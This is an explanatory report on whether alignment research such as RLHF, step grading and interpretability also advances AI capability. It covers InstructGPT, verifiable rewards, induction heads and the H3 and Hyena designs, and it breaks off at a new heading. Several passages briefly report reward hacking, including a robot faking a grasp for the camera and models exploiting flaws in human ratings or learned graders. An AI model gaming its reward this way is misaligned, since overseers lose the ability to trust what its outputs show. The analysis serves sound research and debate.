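# Whether understanding a model well enough to align it also teaches how to improve it

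## What does it mean to call alignment research dual-use?

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers and some of their critics call it dual-use because they think it can't be separated from work on making AI more powerful, since learning to steer a model also teaches people how to improve it. This matters most to those who expect very capable AI to be dangerous. Many of them took up alignment research to address the danger before it arrives, and if their results also bring more capable systems sooner, that offsets some of their progress.

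### How developers build a language model

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage and has learned a great deal about the world, but it is a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

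Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, shapes how the model behaves and part of what it can do. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods replace much of the human judging with written principles or with a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Once the model is deployed, its developer can still add hidden instructions to each conversation and run separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

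The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Developers also do much of their alignment work in post-training, using many of the same methods, so some overlap is likely. But using the same methods for both does not mean that an alignment result produces a capability result, or the reverse.

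Alignment is how far a model tries to do what its developers or users intend, and capability is what it can do when it tries. A model that praises a user's business plan despite knowing it is bad has an alignment problem, while a model that honestly attempts a proof and fails lacks a capability. Elicitation, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has, is hard to classify as either, because a higher score alone doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or made better use of an existing one. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and computes.

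A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that safety research causes unintentionally. The alignment tax is the performance or money a developer loses by making a model aligned. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, which are persuading developers to accept it and reducing it. The tax can also be negative, meaning that aligning a model improves it. The LessWrong post *the case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of GPT-4, which it describes as both more useful and better aligned than its pretrained version. One commenter objected that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing in this example, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. Another pointed out that even if alignment work improves today's products on average, a safe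 version of a far more powerful future AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

"Dual-use" also has an older and more common meaning, which covers any technology that serves both good and harmful ends, such as nuclear physics. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, apply this meaning to alignment. They call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" because the procedure that trains a model to refuse bomb-making instructions will also train it to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Much of their evidence comes from practices that others have documented. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.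 Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, with researchers planning for its misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that techniques for fine-grained control of a model's behaviour may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. All of this could be true even if no alignment finding had ever made a model more capable, so from here on this report uses "dual-use" only for research done for alignment that also raises capability.

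### Four readings of the claim

People who call alignment research dual-use in this narrower sense may mean any of four things:

1. By definition: a model that does what people ask is a more useful model, so progress on alignment already is progress on usefulness.
2. By technique: a method invented to train or steer one kind of behaviour works on other kinds too, plain competence included.
3. By knowledge: whoever understands why a model behaves as it does can see where it loses performance, and can repair the loss.
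4. By person: the skills that make somebody good at alignment research also make that person good at improving models.

Suppose a team studies a chatbot that gives way when a user confidently suggests a wrong answer. It solves 80 of 100 school mathematics problems when the user suggests nothing, but only 55 when the user suggests a wrong answer. In most of the cases where the chatbot gave way, the team finds the right answer represented in its internal activity, along with a signal that tracks how sure the user sounds. Damping that signal raises the score with wrong suggestions from 55 to 78 and leaves the score without suggestions at 80.

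If capability means usefulness, alignment research improves capability by definition. A chatbot trained to stand its ground when users push back is more useful, even though this training taught it no mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, similarly argues that alignment difficulties may hold back capability itself, because people cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research or in products. That is plausible as a claim about what people get out of a system. But what the system can do when it tries is a different quantity, and the definition makes the claim certain only by treating the two as the same. Even under this definition, not everything that improves capability is alignment research, since faster chips also make AI more useful.

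Another team could reuse the technique in the invented finding by looking for whatever signal makes a coding model abandon long tasks early, and damping it. This might fail, since one success does not establish how general the technique is. A real example came up in the comments on *the case for a negative alignment tax*. A developer can script an AI agent to think through the consequences of an action before taking it, and can have it consider ethics, cost, or the chance of success. The ethics check makes the agent slightly slower, so the alignment use carries a small tax, while using the same step to consider the chance of success should make the agent more competent. The post's defenders replied by distinguishing methods that people can use for either alignment or capability from methods that improve both at once. A method of the first kind raises capability only if somebody uses it for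 that purpose.

On the knowledge reading, the value is in the diagnosis. The developer now knows that a wrong hint lowers the score by 25 points, may suspect that a wrong comment in a file of code does similar damage, and can change the training data without using the team's recipe. On the reading by person, the finding hardly matters. The team knows how to record internal activity, build controlled tests and run training jobs, and a company could reassign it to improving mathematics scores next week even if the experiment had failed.

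### How strong is the claim?

Let a finding change alignment by A and general capability by C. The claim then comes in three strengths:

- Always: for every finding, if A > 0, then C > 0.
- On average: the mean of C, taken over all findings with A > 0, is positive.
- Sometimes: at least one finding has both A > 0 and C > 0.

The strong claim, that every alignment finding also improves capability, is false if even one finding improves alignment without affecting capability. That counterexample would not refute the weaker claims. Few people dispute the weakest, that some alignment findings improve capability, and RLHF is the usual example. The claim that alignment findings improve capability on average is harder to interpret. If a hundred findings had no effect on capability and one had a very large positive effect, the average would be positive even though the typical finding added nothing.

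The value of C depends on which test counts as general capability, so whoever runs the experiment has to choose that test beforehand. In the invented case, C is zero on plain mathematics problems and 23 points on problems with a wrong hint. Someone defending the strong claim can also say that C was positive but too small to detect, or that it will show up later when other people use the work. If those replies are always accepted, no experiment could count against the claim, so the fair question to test is whether C is large enough to measure.

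None of the three versions compares C with A, though that comparison may matter most to someone choosing what to work on. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund for safety work. It assumes that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable" and treats their overlap as a matter of degree. The fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capability stays below a threshold. The more safety a unit of funding buys relative to the capability it adds as a side effect, the higher that threshold can be. Such a rule is useful only if projects differ a good deal in how much they advance capability.

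What the strong claim says and what evidence it needs depend on the reading. On the definitional reading, the strong claim is automatically true, with the drawback already described. The technique and knowledge readings need evidence for each finding. The reading by person doesn't involve A or C. Its strong form is that every skilled alignment researcher could also raise capability, and a single one who couldn't would be a counterexample.

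### Is the overlap built in?

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, has argued that any alignment research with direct applications is inherently dual-use. Steiner reasons that present-day AI systems already have something like a motivational system, and that designing it better makes them better products, because a brilliant system that does not do what its owner wants is worth little. Other people will therefore want to use the research for the same purpose as its inventors. Steiner sees robustness research differently, because an alignment researcher may study how to keep a model reliable on unusual inputs as one step in a larger plan, while somebody else may use the results without pursuing the rest of that plan.

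Steiner is partly reassured by the inherent kind of dual use, since a motivational design clever enough to make a dangerous AI feasible is presumably clever enough to use in a safe one. But the same research can also raise the economic value of large systems that make plans in the real world before anyone knows how to build them safely. Steiner also argues that alignment researchers' effect is not negligible, even though there are only a few hundred of them among some 300,000 people working on AI. Only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning appeared at one major conference in 2022, and few of those considered very advanced AI. Steiner guesses that an alignment researcher on such a topic effectively competes with about ten people.

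Steiner's argument mainly uses the definitional reading, with the reading by technique added for robustness. It falls short of the strong claim because Steiner exempts abstract work on what it would mean for an AI to share human values, which few others have a use for. The argument is about what makes a product valuable, so it leaves open how much of the gain is capability in the strict sense.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that alignment research and capabilities research can be clearly separated. Ngo argues that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that using them to classify research causes problems. Good research tends to have effects far outside its original area, as when the study of the stars produced laws that also govern objects on Earth. Ngo's examples from AI include methods for helping people check AI output, which can catch misbehaviour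 but can also clean up training data. In one study, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Ngo also points to techniques for getting a model to report what it knows, which might one day extract knowledge about protein folding from a system that predicts protein shapes.

Ngo gives two other reasons why research is hard to sort into "alignment" and "capabilities." First, alignment researchers disagree about how AI would go wrong, so they disagree about which effects of research are good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful. Second, most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task and fits neither category, so comparing the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers is misleading.

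Ngo proposes sorting research by its approach instead of its effects. He first asks whether the work targets a model's average performance or its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. He then asks whether it engineers something that works, studies behaviour from outside, or tries to understand the model's internal reasoning. Ngo reserves "alignment research" for work that tries to understand the internal reasoning behind worst-case behaviour, and "capabilities research" for work that engineers better average performance, such as making models bigger. RLHF and the detailed study of a model's internal mechanisms fall in between, and people argue about these two cases most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) supports the focus on worst cases on the grounds that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody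 can make it do. The 0.1% of cases a system fails may therefore be more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%. Sorting by approach helps with the dual-use question because calling work "alignment research" no longer settles whether it raises capability, which has to be measured instead.

### Alignment as a selling point

The physicist Michael Nielsen has made an argument that sounds similar. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argued that technical alignment tends to speed up AI development because it makes systems more attractive to consumers, and often to governments and the media. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, used RLHF as an example, arguing that it made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass public and that ChatGPT's success helped set off a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls such work "market-supplied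 safety", meaning safety that companies provide because customers react badly when it is missing. Microsoft learned this in 2016, when users taught its chatbot Tay to post racial slurs.

Every step in that argument is economic. Alignment makes a product acceptable, the product attracts money and talent, and these speed up progress. Nielsen's conclusion would hold even if C were zero for every alignment finding, so it differs from the four readings, and test scores can't support or refute it.

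Nielsen does come close to the knowledge reading in one place, writing that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". The examples come from physics and biology. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Nielsen suggests, as no more than a rule of thumb, that people who learn how to produce a good outcome can often produce the opposite one. Applied to language models, this would mean that a developer who can make a model more honest can also make it less honest. Ball and Hackemann describe this kind of misuse, which doesn't require the model to become more capable.

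## How did training on human feedback make models more useful?

RLHF began as an answer to a safety problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, according to a rule that somebody has to write. In a video game, the rule can simply be the score. It is much harder to write a rule for tidying a table, and a program that pursues a slightly wrong rule may satisfy it without doing what its owner wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed that the program learn the rule from people's judgements instead, which they described as a step towards dealing with misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

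OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team, described a method in which a person watches two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The program fits a reward function to those choices and trains on it. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* called a person's chance to spot and correct undesired behaviour "a crucial part of any safety system". The method also improved performance on some tasks, where agents that learned from people beat agents that trained on the true score, probably because people rewarded useful intermediate behaviour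 that the score ignored.

Much of the method came from outside alignment research. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human feedback that goes back to at least 2009. Their formula for turning choices into scores dates from 1952, and they took their training algorithms from general reinforcement learning research. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the basic idea to economists who inferred what people want from what they choose. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, using at most a few hours of human time.

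### How RLHF trains a language model

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which OpenAI's customers had submitted. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised model.
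2. Comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The supervised model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers likelier. No person judged these answers.

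The reward model gives each answer one number. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

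The team trained the reward model by penalising it −log P for each comparison, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the contractor picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and 1.31 if the contractor picked B. Training adjusts the model's scores to minimise the total penalty. The team asked for rankings because ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

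The reward model correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data it had trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have.

In the third step, the language model doesn't simply maximise the score. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises the average of:

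r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and p₀ is the probability that the supervised model gives to it. The second term penalizes drift from the supervised model, and β, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.02, scales the penalty. If training has made an answer 150 times as likely, the logarithm is about 5 and the penalty is only 0.1. But small changes add up over a long answer. If each word of a 500-word answer has become 22% more likely, the logarithm is about 99 and the penalty is about 2.0, enough to cancel the score of the better answer in the example above.

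The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers that contractors ranked. If the language model can change freely, it may find strange answers that score highly but people would dislike. Contractors' ratings were poor when β, the penalty's weight, was 0, and when it was 2, a value that kept the model too close to its starting point. The best value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

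### What people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues called the trained models InstructGPT. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and asked contractors which answers were better. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

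Demonstrations alone account for part of the gain, since the supervised model also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given the helpful prompt. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73% of the time, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal.

This training took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training the largest supervised model took 4.9, and training the largest InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6% as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more from investing in alignment than from training larger models. This strongly supports the definitional reading, on which a model that does what people ask is more useful. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and people still dispute how much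 its success sped up AI as a whole.

### What the benchmarks showed

However, reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard academic tests, an effect Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. To reduce it, they changed the third step so that some updates raised the reward and others raised the probability of text like GPT-3's pretraining data. This added a term to the objective, γ · log p(pretraining text), with γ set to 27.8.

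The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes worked examples. Higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Picking the sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

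Raising the drift penalty was a simpler remedy, but in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the losses remained even when the penalty's weight was 100 times its usual value. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, though it doubled the training time and did not fix everything. With no worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for InstructGPT. The supervised model had already fallen to 15.8, so most of that loss came from imitating demonstrations.

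RLHF alone made the model better at following instructions but worse at all four tasks. If these tasks measure general capability, this result is a counterexample to the claim that every alignment gain is also a capability gain. The repaired version improved slightly on one task and stayed about the same or got slightly worse on the others, so the net effect on capability was close to zero.

### Elicitation or new ability?

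OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that training on human feedback "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argued that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, which was too little to teach the model much.

That argument isn't decisive by itself, because a small amount of well-chosen training might teach a lot, but other results point the same way. A good prompt recovered part of the gain, even though prompting teaches the model nothing permanent. In one coding example, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, so it had the ability but used it unreliably. InstructGPT could write a story in French when asked in French, although more than 96% of the prompts in its training data were in English.

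The small model gives the clearest evidence of what human feedback changed. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it scored well below GPT-3 on reading comprehension (58.3 against 69.8) and DROP (23.9 against 35.3). It was more likely to attempt the task in the prompt and less able to do hard tasks. The preference result therefore doesn't prove that RLHF improves ability as much as a hundredfold increase in size.

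The alignment gain may also be smaller than it seems, because contractors reward answers that look good to them. Casper and colleagues point out that a model can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate highly. In the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People can misjudge text too. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people who checked model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. RLHF also made InstructGPT more likely to follow bad instructions. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

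### Grading each step of the reasoning

People who can't reliably judge a finished answer may do better by judging the reasoning behind it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on competition-style mathematics. They compared training a reward model only on whether a solution reached the right final answer (outcome supervision) with training it on whether each step was correct (process supervision).

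Lightman and colleagues had alignment reasons for preferring process supervision. Reasoning is easier to follow when each step has to satisfy a person. A model rewarded only for final answers may learn to reach them by bad reasoning, or to exploit flaws in the check. They cite earlier work by Jonathan Uesato and others, in which grading the steps reduced the number of right answers that came from wrong reasoning.

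Contractors marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. All the solutions came from a single model, which Lightman and colleagues had built from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. The reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step is correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying these chances together. A four-step solution in which every step has a 95% chance scores 0.81. If one of those steps has only a 20% chance, the score drops to 0.17, and the low estimate for that step shows where the mistake probably is. A reward model trained only on whether final answers are correct has to infer where the mistake is.

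For each test problem, the generator wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one. With process supervision, the pick was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems, much more often than with outcome supervision. But the outcome-trained model had been trained on about ten times as many solutions, and these weren't chosen to be hard to judge. The team therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large reward model in place of human graders, and process supervision did better again. It also did better on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, getting 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

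Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax because the technique made the system more accurate and also had properties they wanted for safety. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve existing models, included step grading and put the gain at about 8% over outcome supervision.

The experiment measured the accuracy gain directly, while the safety benefit rests on argument and earlier research. The gain came from selecting among the generator's solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the generator with reinforcement learning, so every solution the reward model picked was one the generator could already write. Some of these solved problems that the generator got right in only a few attempts out of a hundred.

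### Replacing people with automatic checks

In mathematics and much of programming, developers can train on verifiable rewards without a reward model. In the simplest version, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its reasoning and then a final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and this kind of training is now standard.

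*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as an improvement on RLHF because it needs no human feedback. That holds only where answers can be checked, and there is no answer key for a business plan or a condolence letter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, more carefully treats preference as one of several possible training signals.

Developers of reasoning models kept the basic loop of RLHF, in which a model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They dropped the human comparisons and the reward model fitted to them, which had supplied the information about what people want.

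The algorithms came from general reinforcement learning research. PPO, from 2017, was not designed for language models. DeepSeek's GRPO, a popular successor, has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group's average. The practice of having models write out their reasoning came from research on getting better answers from them. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as a merger of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The page also shows that some of the people carried over, including Lightman, the first author of the step-grading paper.

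Step grading is still used, in a changed form. Human labels are expensive, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd that does without them. A model writes several continuations of a partly finished solution, and the latest step's grade is the share of them that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. This gives the precise feedback that Lightman and colleagues wanted, but the grade now measures how often a step leads to the right answer, and no person has endorsed the reasoning. That removes much of the alignment case for step grading, though it is still useful for improving capability. Other researchers take the score from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

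*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step grader is itself a model, so a language model can again learn to exploit its mistakes, which automatic checks of the final answer had made much harder.

This history fits the technique reading better than the definitional one. Alignment researchers had shown that a training loop worked on large language models, and other developers then changed the source of the reward and used the loop to improve competence as well. But the gain in competence came from that later work, and general reinforcement learning research had already supplied most of the loop's parts.

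### Do verifiable rewards teach anything new?

The question about InstructGPT, whether training brought out old abilities or added new ones, also applies to training on verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested it by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models that had this training did better with one attempt, but the same models without it overtook them when given many attempts. The paper concludes that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

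In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 120 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. Training raised a small open model's accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 61.6% and the trained one 61.4%.

They then looked for the source of the single-attempt gain. They had the untrained model write each solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next word differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35%. Copying the trained model's habits by rule didn't work. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before rechecking its work, but forcing that word in at fixed places cut the untrained model's accuracy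 to 4.5%. Training had helped by changing which word the model chose at particular moments.

Other researchers think that reinforcement learning does build new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it improves small steps the model can already do, which the model then combines into chains of reasoning it could not produce before. Both sides could be right, because the same improvement can look like elicitation on a short problem and like a new ability on a long one. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises the chance of getting each step right from 60% to 90%. On a ten-step problem, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 0.6% to 35%, but the untrained model still has a 79% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. On a twenty-step problem, the untrained model's chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is below 1%, while the trained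 model succeeds 12% of the time on a single attempt.

Experiments with chained problems give mixed support to this view. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that had the individual skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems built by joining simpler ones, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 69% after this training, against 40% after training without joined problems. The largest, with 30 billion, scored 78% against 58%.

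All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the experiments can't show how much new ability a far longer training run adds. Where reinforcement learning does add a skill, the reward comes from an automatic check rather than from human preferences. Alignment research contributed to such gains only through the training loop and the people who had learned to run it.

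## Has interpretability research produced better or cheaper models?

Interpretability is meant to give developers knowledge of how a model works, rather than a training method like RLHF, so it is the most direct test of whether understanding a model teaches people how to improve it. People who learn how a model computes its answers may see how to build one that computes them better or more efficiently. This has happened both in designing new models and in running existing ones. But alignment researchers made only some of the underlying findings, and several of the gains owe more to older ideas or simple measurements than to an understanding of what the model is doing.

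### Induction heads

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes information between them through units called attention heads. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what it offers to other tokens, and the value is the content it passes on. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

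output = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The weights add up to 1. If one earlier key matches the query much better than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and the head in effect copies that token's value.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that some heads use this machinery to continue patterns (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", these heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. Two heads in different layers work together to do this. The earlier one adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head, called an induction head, searches for a token that followed "cat", finds "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This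 works with any tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together.

Olsson and colleagues were motivated by safety. They hoped that by understanding a model's internal structure, people could fix present safety problems more systematically and anticipate later ones. They also worried that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given, makes its behaviour after a long conversation harder to predict.

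Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, and studied 34 transformers during training to check. Models gained most of this ability in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability also appeared at that time. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case "preliminary and indirect".

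### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive on long texts. Each token's query has to meet every earlier key, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million. State-space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at every token:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ
yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

Here u is the incoming token, x is the memory, y is the output, and training sets the matrices A to D. Each token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before it. But in 2022, these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

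In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to look for the reason. In the induction-head task, a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space designs, and H3 is the new one.

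| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities. They could not reliably remember what came after a particular event, and they could not compare tokens at different places in the text. H3 supplies both by stacking two memories and multiplying their outputs by projections of the input:

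output = Q · SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) · V )

Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". When the model reads "3", its short-term memory (SSM_shift) still holds the preceding token. The first multiplication passes "3" into the long-term memory (SSM_diag) only if that token was "a", and "3" stays there for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication detects the match and outputs "3".

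Interpretability mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to care about these tasks. They cite Olsson and colleagues for the view that such abilities account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, though Olsson and colleagues were less certain that this holds for large models. The associative-recall task came from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others on giving neural networks a fast-changing memory.

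The toy results did carry over to real text. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is hesitating between, so lower is better. On a collection of web pages, models with about 125 million parameters reached these perplexities:

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers kept |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
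| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A transformer of the same size reached 20.6. Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points and came close to the transformer. When Fu and colleagues kept two ordinary attention layers in each model, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points, and both hybrids beat the transformer. Gated State Spaces had scored barely above chance on the induction-head task, but the two attention layers evidently made up for most of what it couldn't do, so H3 added little in the version people would want to use.

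Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, compared with 5.7 for another group's transformer of the same size. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speedup came from the fixed-size memory that state-space models generally have, not from induction heads.

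Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) relied on interpretability more openly in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the recall and induction tasks harder by enlarging the vocabulary, to see how quickly each design failed. From the tests they drew three properties of attention worth copying: the way it mixes tokens depends on the text, its parameter count doesn't grow with the text's length, and it can connect any two positions.

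Their operator, Hyena, repeats a pair of cheap steps N times:

z₁ = v, then zₙ₊₁ = xₙ · (hₙ ∗ zₙ)

The ∗ is a convolution, which mixes each position with all earlier ones using learned weights that depend only on distance. Multiplying by xₙ, a projection of the input, makes the result depend on the text. With N = 2 and a particular choice of convolution, this is H3. For a text of L tokens, Hyena's computation grows with N · L · log₂ L, while attention's grows with L². At 65,536 tokens, L² is about 4.3 billion and L · log₂ L is about 1 million. Hyena ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention at that length. This advantage was much smaller than the ratio between those two numbers because attention makes better use of existing chips.

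Hyena used no attention layers. With 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile with 20% fewer computing operations. On recall and reasoning tasks with very long inputs, it beat earlier alternatives to attention by more than 50 percentage points.

Alignment researchers cite H3 more often than any other case when they argue about whether to publish interpretability findings. It supports the weakest claim, that some research done for alignment also improves capability. It also fits the knowledge reading well, since Fu and colleagues used a finding about why transformers work to diagnose what other models were missing. But the H3 models were small even for their time.

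### What became of the recall tests

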